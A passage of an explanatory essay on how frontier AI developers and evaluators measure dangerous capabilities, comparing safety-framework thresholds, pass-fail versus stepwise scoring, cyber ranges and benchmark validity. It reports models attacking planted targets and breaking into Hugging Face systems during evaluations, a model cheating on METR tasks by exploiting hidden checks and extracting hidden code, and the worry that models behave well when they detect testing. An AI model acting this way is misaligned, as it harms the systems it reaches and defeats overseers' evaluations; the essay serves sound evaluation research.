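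The direct way to measure what a model adds is to give the same task to people with and without it. In an invented example, five of 20 novices complete a harmless laboratory task alone, and 11 of another 20 complete it with a model's help. The success rate is 25% without the model and 55% with it. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about 1 to 59 percentage points, so the model might have made almost no difference or more than tripled the success rate. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 21 and 39 points. The need for ten times as many volunteers is one reason developers would like a quick substitute.

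OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity doesn't need this kind of comparison because it concerns what a model can do without human help. Testers can give the model a target and see whether it can break into it. The two capabilities need different experiments as well as different questions, so a single format would suit one of them badly.

### Where the thresholds are

Once designers know how to measure a capability, they have to decide how much of it is too much. The next table gives the thresholds, in shortened wording, from version 2 of OpenAI's framework, version 3.4 of Anthropic's and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's.

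| Danger | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | **High:** helps novices create known threats. **Critical:** enables experts to develop highly dangerous new ones, or completes the engineering of a threat without people | **Non-novel:** significantly helps people with basic technical training. **Novel:** replaces scarce world-leading specialists | Helps actors with low to medium resources cause severe harm; a lower "tracked" level covers significant harm. Includes nuclear and radiological threats |
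| Cyberattack | **High:** automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws. **Critical:** does so for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carries out novel attacks given only a goal | No threshold | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe harm |
| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (exploratory) |
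| Automated AI research | **High:** worth a mid-career engineer to every researcher. **Critical:** a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Replaces all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress | Substantially accelerates progress; at a higher level, fully automates any team that works on AI capabilities |
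| Loss of control | Research subject only | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely | Enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company can't rule out its undermining human control |

The companies agree most about biology and least about manipulation. Even when they track the same danger, they set different thresholds. For automated research, Anthropic counts a doubling of the pace of progress as dramatic acceleration, if it is plausible that automation accounts for much of it. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). OpenAI's speed threshold for Critical is five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. If AI tripled the pace at both companies, measured from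 the same starting point, Anthropic's model would cross its threshold, but OpenAI's would fall short of Critical by the speed measure.

Verdicts from different companies are therefore hard to compare, and a company can have safeguards against a risk without setting a threshold for it. Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattack, yet the company released one model in two forms partly because of that risk. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two are configurations of the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use, and its extra safeguards stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

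### Why one grade would not be enough

The main reason for keeping the parts separate is that different capabilities call for different safeguards. OpenAI's High level shows this well because the label is the same in all three areas while the requirements are not:

| Capability at High | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against the model's own actions |
|---|---|---|---|
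| Biology and chemistry | Required | Required before outside release | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Required | Required for outside release | Required for large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Required | Not listed | Not listed |

A model that can help a novice make a pathogen is dangerous mainly in the hands of that novice, so its developer has to control what outside users can do with it. A model that is good at breaking into computers may also threaten the company that runs it. OpenAI worries that such a model, if it could also act for long periods without direction, could get past the isolation and monitoring that contain it, leaving the company unable to track any other risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, notes that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

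Suppose OpenAI had replaced the three verdicts with one, and a model was rated High. If the company applied every safeguard in the table, a model that was High only in self-improvement would needlessly refuse biology students. If it applied only the security controls common to all three rows, a model that was High in biology would help anyone who asked about weapons. To avoid both mistakes, the company would need to know which capability had produced the rating.

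Google DeepMind similarly varies how well it would protect a model from theft. It uses a scale of security levels from the research organisation RAND, and recommends a strengthened form of level 2 for models that reach its critical capability levels in weapons, cyberattack or manipulation. It recommends level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research and level 4 for models that fully automate it. A thief with a model that fully automates AI research might soon build others with every capability on the list. The company accepts weaker protection for cyber models because defenders can use AI too, and because stricter security would slow useful work.

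The safeguards a model needs also depend on where it is used. For misuse, Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards only when outsiders get access. For the higher levels of AI research capability, it also requires them for high-risk use inside the company, where the model could influence the next generation of models before any customer sees it.

Some safeguards serve more than one purpose. If a model reached Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, the company would apply protections at least as strong as those it already has for non-novel ones and extend them to more kinds of use. A classifier that screens for dangerous biology can cover both kinds of weapon, and good security helps against any kind of thief. This overlap is a reason to merge some verdicts, but not those on biology and AI research, because the people who could do harm, the place where they would do it and the most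 useful precautions are mostly different.

### What the verdicts of 2026 triggered

OpenAI acted on Astra before it had reached a firm conclusion about the model. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that, based on several days of tests and the opinions of experts, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence as preliminary but gave it as one of two reasons for stronger safeguards at every stage of training. The other was that OpenAI's agents had compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, the first of its models to do so.

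OpenAI's safeguards addressed two dangers. One was malicious users, so the company trained Astra to refuse more requests. In a test set of attempts to trick the model into helping with prohibited cyber work, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 still got past Astra's refusals, so OpenAI also uses classifiers that check conversations from outside the model and a stricter policy for accounts it considers risky. It first offered Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later.

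The other danger was that Astra might attack something without anyone asking it to. To assess this, OpenAI had to test the model's tendencies, which Shevlane and colleagues had separated from capability. The company took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident and planted targets that a model could attack instead of solving the task. Without the safeguards it would have in public use, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those targets in 56% of tests that simulated the original conditions. Astra never did, although it was the more capable model, and nobody could have predicted that from a capability score.

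The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how Astra will behave outside the test. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a model that detects it is being tested could behave well for that reason, and a model able to find unknown flaws in a browser might also detect that a target was planted. OpenAI added monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task, though they sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

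The verdict also exposed a gap in OpenAI's rules, which set a clear threshold for acting but left most of the response undecided. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI is to respond to a Critical capability by halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had not specified them at the time, so in effect it wrote the standard while deciding whether it had met it. In 2026 OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls, and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Four days later it announced both the verdict and its view that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release.

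A finding that a model has not reached a threshold can also have consequences. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force. Crossing it would have required a written case that the company had dealt with the main risks of misalignment. Anthropic also admitted that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised sabotage risk reports for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it still published one for Opus 4.6 as a precaution because its tests could no longer firmly rule the threshold out.

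By May, Anthropic's policy evaluations covered chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports all three and concludes that the model did not advance beyond Anthropic's most capable one. Comparing a new model with a stronger one saves effort if the stronger model's assessment was sound and the new model is not better in some narrow field.

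People make the final judgement at all three companies. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It requires an outside review only when a risk report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out important information, or when the trust that helps govern the company asks for one. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes Google's framework as improved but still reliant on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

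## What information does a pass-fail result lose?

However many tests a company runs, someone eventually has to turn the scores into a yes or a no. The simplest rules are to average the scores and compare the average with a threshold, to require every score to reach the threshold, or to require only one of them to reach it. Suppose the threshold is 80 and two invented models, an all-rounder and a specialist, have taken tests in biology, cybersecurity and AI research:

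| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | AI research | Average reaches 80? | All reach 80? | Any reaches 80? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-rounder | 50 | 50 | 50 | No (50) | No | No |
| Specialist | 95 | 30 | 25 | No (50) | No | Yes |

The averaging rule clears both models because each averages 50, and the all-must-pass rule also clears both. Only the any-one rule flags the specialist, whose biology score is far above the level at which its developer wanted safeguards.

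The right rule depends on how the scores relate to a harm. Within one threat model, an attacker may need every step to work. A model that can't manage one of the steps can't complete the attack alone, so requiring all of them makes sense, except for steps that the user could do without help. Across threat models, one is enough. A biological weapon does no less harm because the model that helped to make it is bad at hacking. A sensible rule therefore nests the two: a model is dangerous if, in at least one threat model, it reaches the threshold at every step its user can't manage alone. (Each extra threat model is also another chance of a false alarm.)

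An imitation test is closest to a rule that requires a pass in every subject, since one weakness can reveal the machine. A model that is strong in biology but weak at hacking would fail if the judge asked about hacking. A developer who took that failure as a sign of harmlessness would miss the model's ability in biology.

An average pass rate on a single test also hides how a model's chances of success vary from task to task, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out. Suppose two models both average 50% on 20 hacking tasks. The first succeeds half the time at every task, while the second always succeeds at ten tasks and never at the other ten. An attacker who could try each task ten times would almost certainly complete all 20 with the first model but only ten with the second. If the attacker had only one try at a task the second model always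 completes, they would prefer the second model.

### Why a whole-task test warns late

Within one threat model, testers can apply the all-must-pass rule directly by having a model attempt the whole attack and recording whether it succeeds. Suppose the attack has ten steps, the model has the same chance of success at each, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing the attack is then the chance of passing one step, multiplied by itself ten times:

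| Success at each step | Success at the whole task | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 70% | 3% | 75% |
| 80% | 11% | 32% |
| 90% | 35% | 1% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.01% |

When a model improves from 50% to 80% at each step of a ten-step task, its success rate on the whole task rises only to 11%. Improving from 80% to 95% at each step then raises that rate to 60%. A tester who makes ten attempts and records only whether any succeeded will probably see no success until the model is past 70% at every step. The first pass will then seem sudden, even though scores for the separate steps would have risen all along.

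Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how long a task a model can complete from its success rate at each step. If that rate is *p*, the longest task the model can complete half the time has about ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps. That is about 3 steps at 80%, 7 at 90%, 14 at 95% and 69 at 99%. Component tests can therefore also hide important gains, since an improvement from 95% to 99% looks trivial on them but makes the feasible task five times as long.

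Safeguards take time to build, so a developer needs early warning. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps), wanted a continuous, evenly spaced measure of dangerous capability rather than a single indicator or threshold. With such a measure, a developer can see how close a model is to needing new safeguards and can try to forecast when it will reach that point.

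### If the steps are not independent

If testers measure each step's success rate only on attempts that reached that step, multiplying the rates gives the correct success rate for the whole task, even if the steps aren't independent. Component tests measure each step separately, so multiplying their rates can give the wrong answer. A model that succeeds 80% of the time at each of ten steps could complete the whole task anywhere between 0% and 80% of the time. The rate would be 80% if the same attempts succeeded at every step, perhaps because every step depended on understanding the network's layout at the start. It would be 0% if every attempt failed at least one step, which is possible because ten failure rates of 20% add up to more than 100%.

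Real agents can also retry. If the model in the table had two independent tries at each step, knew when it had failed and lost nothing by failing, its success rate at each step would rise from 80% to 96%. It would then complete the whole task 66% of the time instead of 11%. With three tries at each step, it would complete the task 92% of the time.

Agents can also reach the right final answer without passing every milestone. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) estimated agents' success rates on ten tasks by multiplying their success rates at each task's milestones, then compared the estimates with the results of 100 full attempts per task. When a full attempt counted only if the agent had reached every milestone in order, the estimates were accurate for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the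 method consistently underestimated success, and in seven tasks the true rate lay outside the estimate's margin of error. The second comparison is the relevant one for safety because an attacker cares only about the final result.

Multiplying per-step success rates can also overestimate how often a model will complete a long task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. A model that stayed at 99% accuracy per turn would still have the correct total after 15 turns 86% of the time, but within 15 turns even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, was right less than half the time. One cause was that models made more mistakes after earlier errors, which the researchers showed by planting wrong answers in the record of previous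 turns. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, so multiplication may have been less accurate for older models than it is for newer ones.

Researchers still disagree about whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, analysed METR's data on software and research tasks, which METR sorts by how long they take a skilled person. He found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human time fitted the data well. On that model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds at 50% of one-day tasks would succeed at 25% of two-day tasks. After Hamilton (2026) reanalysed the data, Ord concluded instead that the chance of failure probably falls as a task goes on. If so, agents do better on very long tasks than his first model predicted.

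Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that data of this kind cannot support the new conclusion either. Suppose agents have a 50% chance of failing in each hour on half of all tasks, and a 5% chance on the other half. Across all tasks, 27.5% of agents would fail in the first hour, but only 20.5% of those still going would fail in the second and 15% in the third. The failure rate appears to fall, although it is constant in every task, because the remaining agents are mostly working on the easier tasks. Zhao's remedy is to run the same tasks repeatedly. For five leading models in an earlier release of METR's data, the repeated runs are evidence against a steady or falling failure rate, given assumptions that the data can't verify. In a later release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

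Retries and alternative routes make the first success come earlier, while errors that cause further errors delay it, so no single correction to the ten-step table would fit every model and task. To know how close a model is to passing, testers have to record where its attempts stop, which a pass-fail result leaves out.

### What ten failures rule out

Failing every attempt is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability when there are only a few attempts. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%, so ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker with ten attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out a rate above 1%, testers would need 299 failures in a row.

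Testing the milestones separately can put a much tighter limit on a model's success rate with the same number of tries. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a published 2024 test in which a model failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. Forty failures at the whole task would leave open a success rate of up to 8.8%, at 97.5% confidence. Because the model must pass all four milestones, forty failures split evenly among them limit its chance of completing the task in one uninterrupted run to 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%.

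The stronger result assumes that the model can't complete the task without passing every milestone, and that its successes on the milestones don't share a hidden cause. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues casts doubt on the first assumption. If the second were false and a single factor decided whether the model passed each milestone, it would complete the whole task as often as it passed any one of them, and splitting the test up would gain nothing.

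What an attacker loses by failing also matters. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many tries at individual milestones an attacker could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. Based on the forty failures in the test, that number is at least 169 if every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, but only ten if the attacker keeps every milestone already passed. The first case is like a burglar who must start again after setting off the alarm, and the second is like a hacker whose stolen password still works the next day. The test record is the same in both cases, so testers need to know which kind of attacker they are worried about before they can say what it rules out.

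### An attack in 32 steps

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which built Zero Energy, also has a test called The Last Ones that shows both how far a model gets and whether it finishes. It simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. The goal is to steal data from a protected internal database, and the steps form nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

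AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. None of them completed The Last Ones, so a pass-fail test would have recorded seven identical fails. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

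The step count for Opus 4.6 was a reason to expect that a somewhat better model might finish. It also matters for misuse, because a moderately skilled attacker could let the model do the first half of the work and then take over. But 16 of the 32 steps may not be half the difficulty, since the remaining steps may be much harder.

The average also leaves out how much the runs varied. Mythos Preview took roughly 220 steps in its ten attempts, and its three complete runs account for 96 of them. Its seven incomplete runs therefore averaged only about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6, so most of the gap between the two models' averages comes from the three complete runs. A developer who saw all ten results would learn that Mythos Preview usually stopped at around the same point as its predecessor but sometimes finished, which neither the average nor the number of passes shows alone.

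AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, shows why it matters where a model fails. The target is an industrial control system. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete the attack because it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came before the industrial equipment. AISI therefore learned little about the model's ability to attack the equipment itself, but someone who saw only the fail might have concluded that the model was bad at it. The newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

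A pass or fail can also depend on how much computing the testers allow, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* says any single number conceals this. On AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks, each attempt normally stops after 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time at five of the six longest tasks under this limit, and at all six without it. The result also depends on how reliable a model has to be. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the tasks models could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could complete half the time. A model that passed on one-hour tasks when required to succeed half the time would therefore pass only on tasks of 10 to 15 minutes if required to succeed 80% of the time.

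### Four successes against five

One laboratory trial is much harder to interpret, and people on either side might cite it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus.

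Four people with AI help (5.2%) did so, compared with five without it (6.6%). On that result alone, AI made no difference or was a slight hindrance. But 69% of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the other group, and they did it about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. The researchers afterwards fitted a statistical model to the pooled results of the separate tasks and estimated that AI help made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

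Hong and colleagues conclude that tracking progress step by step reveals effects that pass-fail measures miss. The results suggest this but don't establish it. The interval includes both zero effect and a reduction of about a quarter. The researchers also chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that few people had finished, and analyses chosen at that stage are more likely to find chance patterns. The lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than a lead in 21 of 22 separate experiments would be. The same people took part throughout, and anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task would tend to show up again later.

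The trial is also weak evidence that help with separate steps makes no difference to the final result. If one more person in the AI group had finished, the two groups would have been level. The 95% interval for the main result runs from a reduction of about three-quarters to an increase of 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

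The main measure also fell short of a true end-to-end test, because it required participants to pass all three tasks but had them do each one separately. The researchers supplied the DNA for making the virus, so nobody had to carry the product of one task into the next. A person could have passed without being able to run the whole process, and the trial can't show whether AI would have helped with joining the tasks together. It also doesn't set a limit on what newer models could do, since the participants mostly used models from mid-2025.

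### What only the whole task can show

The best argument for an end-to-end test is that a model can pass a test of every component and still fail the whole task. It may lose track of its plan, or misread the result of one step when it starts the next. Sinha and colleagues found models that could do a single step almost perfectly but could not do 15 in a row. AISI warns that even its expert-level hacking challenges test skills in isolation, while real attacks require linking dozens of steps across many machines.

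Component tests can miss differences in how well models combine skills. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded more than 85% of the time on AISI's apprentice-level challenges, about as often as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A battery of only those challenges would have rated the three models roughly equal. The Last Ones separated them because only Mythos Preview could combine the skills from beginning to end.

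This is a good reason to include end-to-end tests in a battery, but testers don't have to report the results as only pass or fail. AISI ran the whole attack and counted the steps each model completed, so it learned that Mythos Preview could link the steps into a complete attack and that Opus 4.6 was getting closer to doing so.

A pass-fail test on Zero Energy would separate GPT-5.6 Sol, which never broke in, from GPT-6 Astra, which broke in on all 11 runs it completed. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure fault cut short the only other run. But the test would give GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra the same mark, even though the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*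 (2026). An attacker with a fixed budget could afford about two and a half times as many attempts with the newer model.

A pass on an end-to-end test also covers only the steps that the test includes. A mistake in Zero Energy's router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so they could skip part of the attack AISI had intended. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. In the next version, AISI plans to start models both outside and inside the network, so that it can separately measure how well they get in and what they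 do once inside.

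## Do the batteries measure what they claim to measure?

The router mistake made a break-in to Zero Energy slightly weaker evidence than AISI had intended. Most tests have faults of this sort, and a battery is a better standard than a single test only if its parts measure roughly what they are supposed to measure. Psychologists call this property construct validity, and they developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. They look for evidence of it in a test's content, its relation to other tests, and how well it predicts what happens outside the test.

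The virology test VCT, which Anthropic lists under its lower biological threshold, illustrates each kind of evidence. It consists of hard questions about why a laboratory procedure has gone wrong. Its content is valid if the questions cover what a weapon-maker would need to know and little else. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a measure can fall short by covering only part of the ability or by rewarding something irrelevant, such as fluent or wordy answers. VCT's ranking of models should also be close to that of another virology test, and less like that of a history test. If VCT predicts real outcomes, a novice with a high-scoring model should get further in a laboratory than one with a low-scoring model.

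*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can produce the same score every time and still miss much of the ability it is meant to measure.

### How much of the ability the tests cover

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied how often designers provide such evidence. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, then narrowed them to 2,189 with a keyword search and to 522 with a language model. From those, 29 experts chose and reviewed 445 articles that each introduced or substantially changed a benchmark.

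About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest could not easily tell whether a difference between models was real or due to chance. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark built from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle harder numbers.

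When two reviewers read the same article, they agreed only moderately, and the benchmarks ranged from reasoning to code generation. The review therefore can't show how good the companies' own tests for dangerous capabilities are. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined those tests by comparing what eight companies had published about biology. Four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published nothing. Ho and Berg counted the biological tests at three other companies, where automatically graded questions made up between 40% and 80% of the total.

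Ho and Berg thought VCT was by far the most informative of the common question sets. They were less impressed by ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors deliberately added to published laboratory protocols. An attacker could look up the correct protocol. None of the tests did much to measure manual skill or access to a well-equipped laboratory, which sceptics emphasise as physical obstacles.

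They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons, but they thought Anthropic was largely right to put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because the tests could not rule that danger out. In their view, a low score is reassuring and a high score is ambiguous, which is the reverse of what we saw with Zero Energy. The difference comes from the type of test. A model that breaks into a network has done the harmful thing itself, so success is informative. A weapon-maker would need more than answers to virology questions, so a model's success at answering them proves little. If the testers got the model's best performance, failure suggests that it can't supply even those answers.

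### Whether tests with the same label agree

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by what their designers said they measured, and compared the model rankings each benchmark produced. They set aside eight benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together or formatting problems had distorted the results.

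Benchmarks for reasoning agreed with benchmarks for knowledge about as well as they agreed with each other. A general factor that affects both would produce this result, and the researchers did not try to remove its effect. Among the safety benchmarks, however, rankings on two tests with the same label, "bias" or "refusal", often had almost no correlation, and sometimes a negative one. The tests may not be badly made, since a word like "bias" can cover several unrelated things. But two companies that report a score under the same label may be reporting different properties.

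One popular bias test, BBQ, seems to measure reasoning rather than bias. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. BBQ's accuracy scores also correlate more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

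Test format also affected the rankings. Desai and colleagues sorted the tests into multiple-choice questions, free answers graded by exact match, and free answers graded by another AI model. Sharing a format predicted agreement between two tests better than sharing a subject did. If a developer's biology and cybersecurity tests are all multiple-choice, their scores may rise together partly because some models are better at multiple-choice questions. Most of the safety labels in the study concern a model's behaviour, so the findings may not apply exactly to tests of virology or hacking. Encouragingly, tests of refusing harmful requests and tests of refusing harmless ones gave clearly different rankings, as their designers intended.

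### Broken questions and leaked answers

A test can cover the right subject and still contain bad questions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real problem reports in open-source software. The model receives the report and the code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix succeeds on hidden checks. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after experts had filtered out faulty tasks from an older benchmark, and says that tracking this kind of skill is an important part of its Preparedness Framework.

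OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, the hidden checks required a detail that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected fixes that worked. In other tasks, the checks covered features nobody had asked for.

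There are about 82 of those faulty tasks, or 16% of the full set. A perfect programmer who couldn't guess the missing details would have scored at most about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%.

Other scores were too high because the answers had leaked. The tasks and their solutions are public, and all three models that OpenAI checked, including one each from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce fixes or exact details for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled the required detail from the software's release notes.

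OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the tasks to be broken, human engineers judged 249 to be, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% were. If that is right, sound tasks account for at most about 70 percentage points of the 80.3% score, so at least about ten points came from broken tasks. Some of those tasks probably had checks too weak to catch an incomplete fix, the most common fault the engineers found.

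### One model, three time horizons

METR uses a broader measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) cautions that this is not how long the model can run. METR times people on a large set of software tasks, records how often the model succeeds at each, and fits a curve to the results. For example, a model that completed 84% of 15-minute tasks, 70% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 30% of 16-hour tasks would have a time horizon of four hours.

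In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy to improve its result. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden checks. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores such runs:

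| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

How to score cheating depends on the threat model. If the worry is that AI will automate research, an answer obtained by cheating should count as a failure because it advances no research. Even then, the 11.3-hour estimate may be too low, since the model might have solved some of those tasks if it had been unable to cheat. If the worry is cyberattack, cheating is evidence that the model can find and exploit flaws, and testers should report it separately.

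METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

The figures were so sensitive partly because the tasks had become too easy. A test is saturated when the best models succeed at nearly everything in it, so it can no longer separate them or set an upper limit on what they can do. METR needs tasks that a model fails, because otherwise it can't find the length at which success drops to half. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks, and that the interval around its 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. With so few informative long tasks left, how a handful are scored can change the result enormously.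 Biology tests had become saturated earlier. Ho and Berg report that by mid-2025 models had outperformed human experts on most of the published question sets.

Testers can add harder tasks, as METR did in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that are more open-ended and take people longer to complete. Such tasks are also harder to grade, so each extension of the scale takes more work than the last.

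### Whether scores predict anything outside the test

Researchers can't check a test's predictions about the worst harms by waiting for a catastrophe or letting volunteers build a weapon. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape its developer's control. They found none whose results could be applied to real conditions with high confidence. The only two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible research may never produce strong evidence of this kind for the most dangerous properties, so a lack of such evidence doesn't show that AI systems lack the capability.

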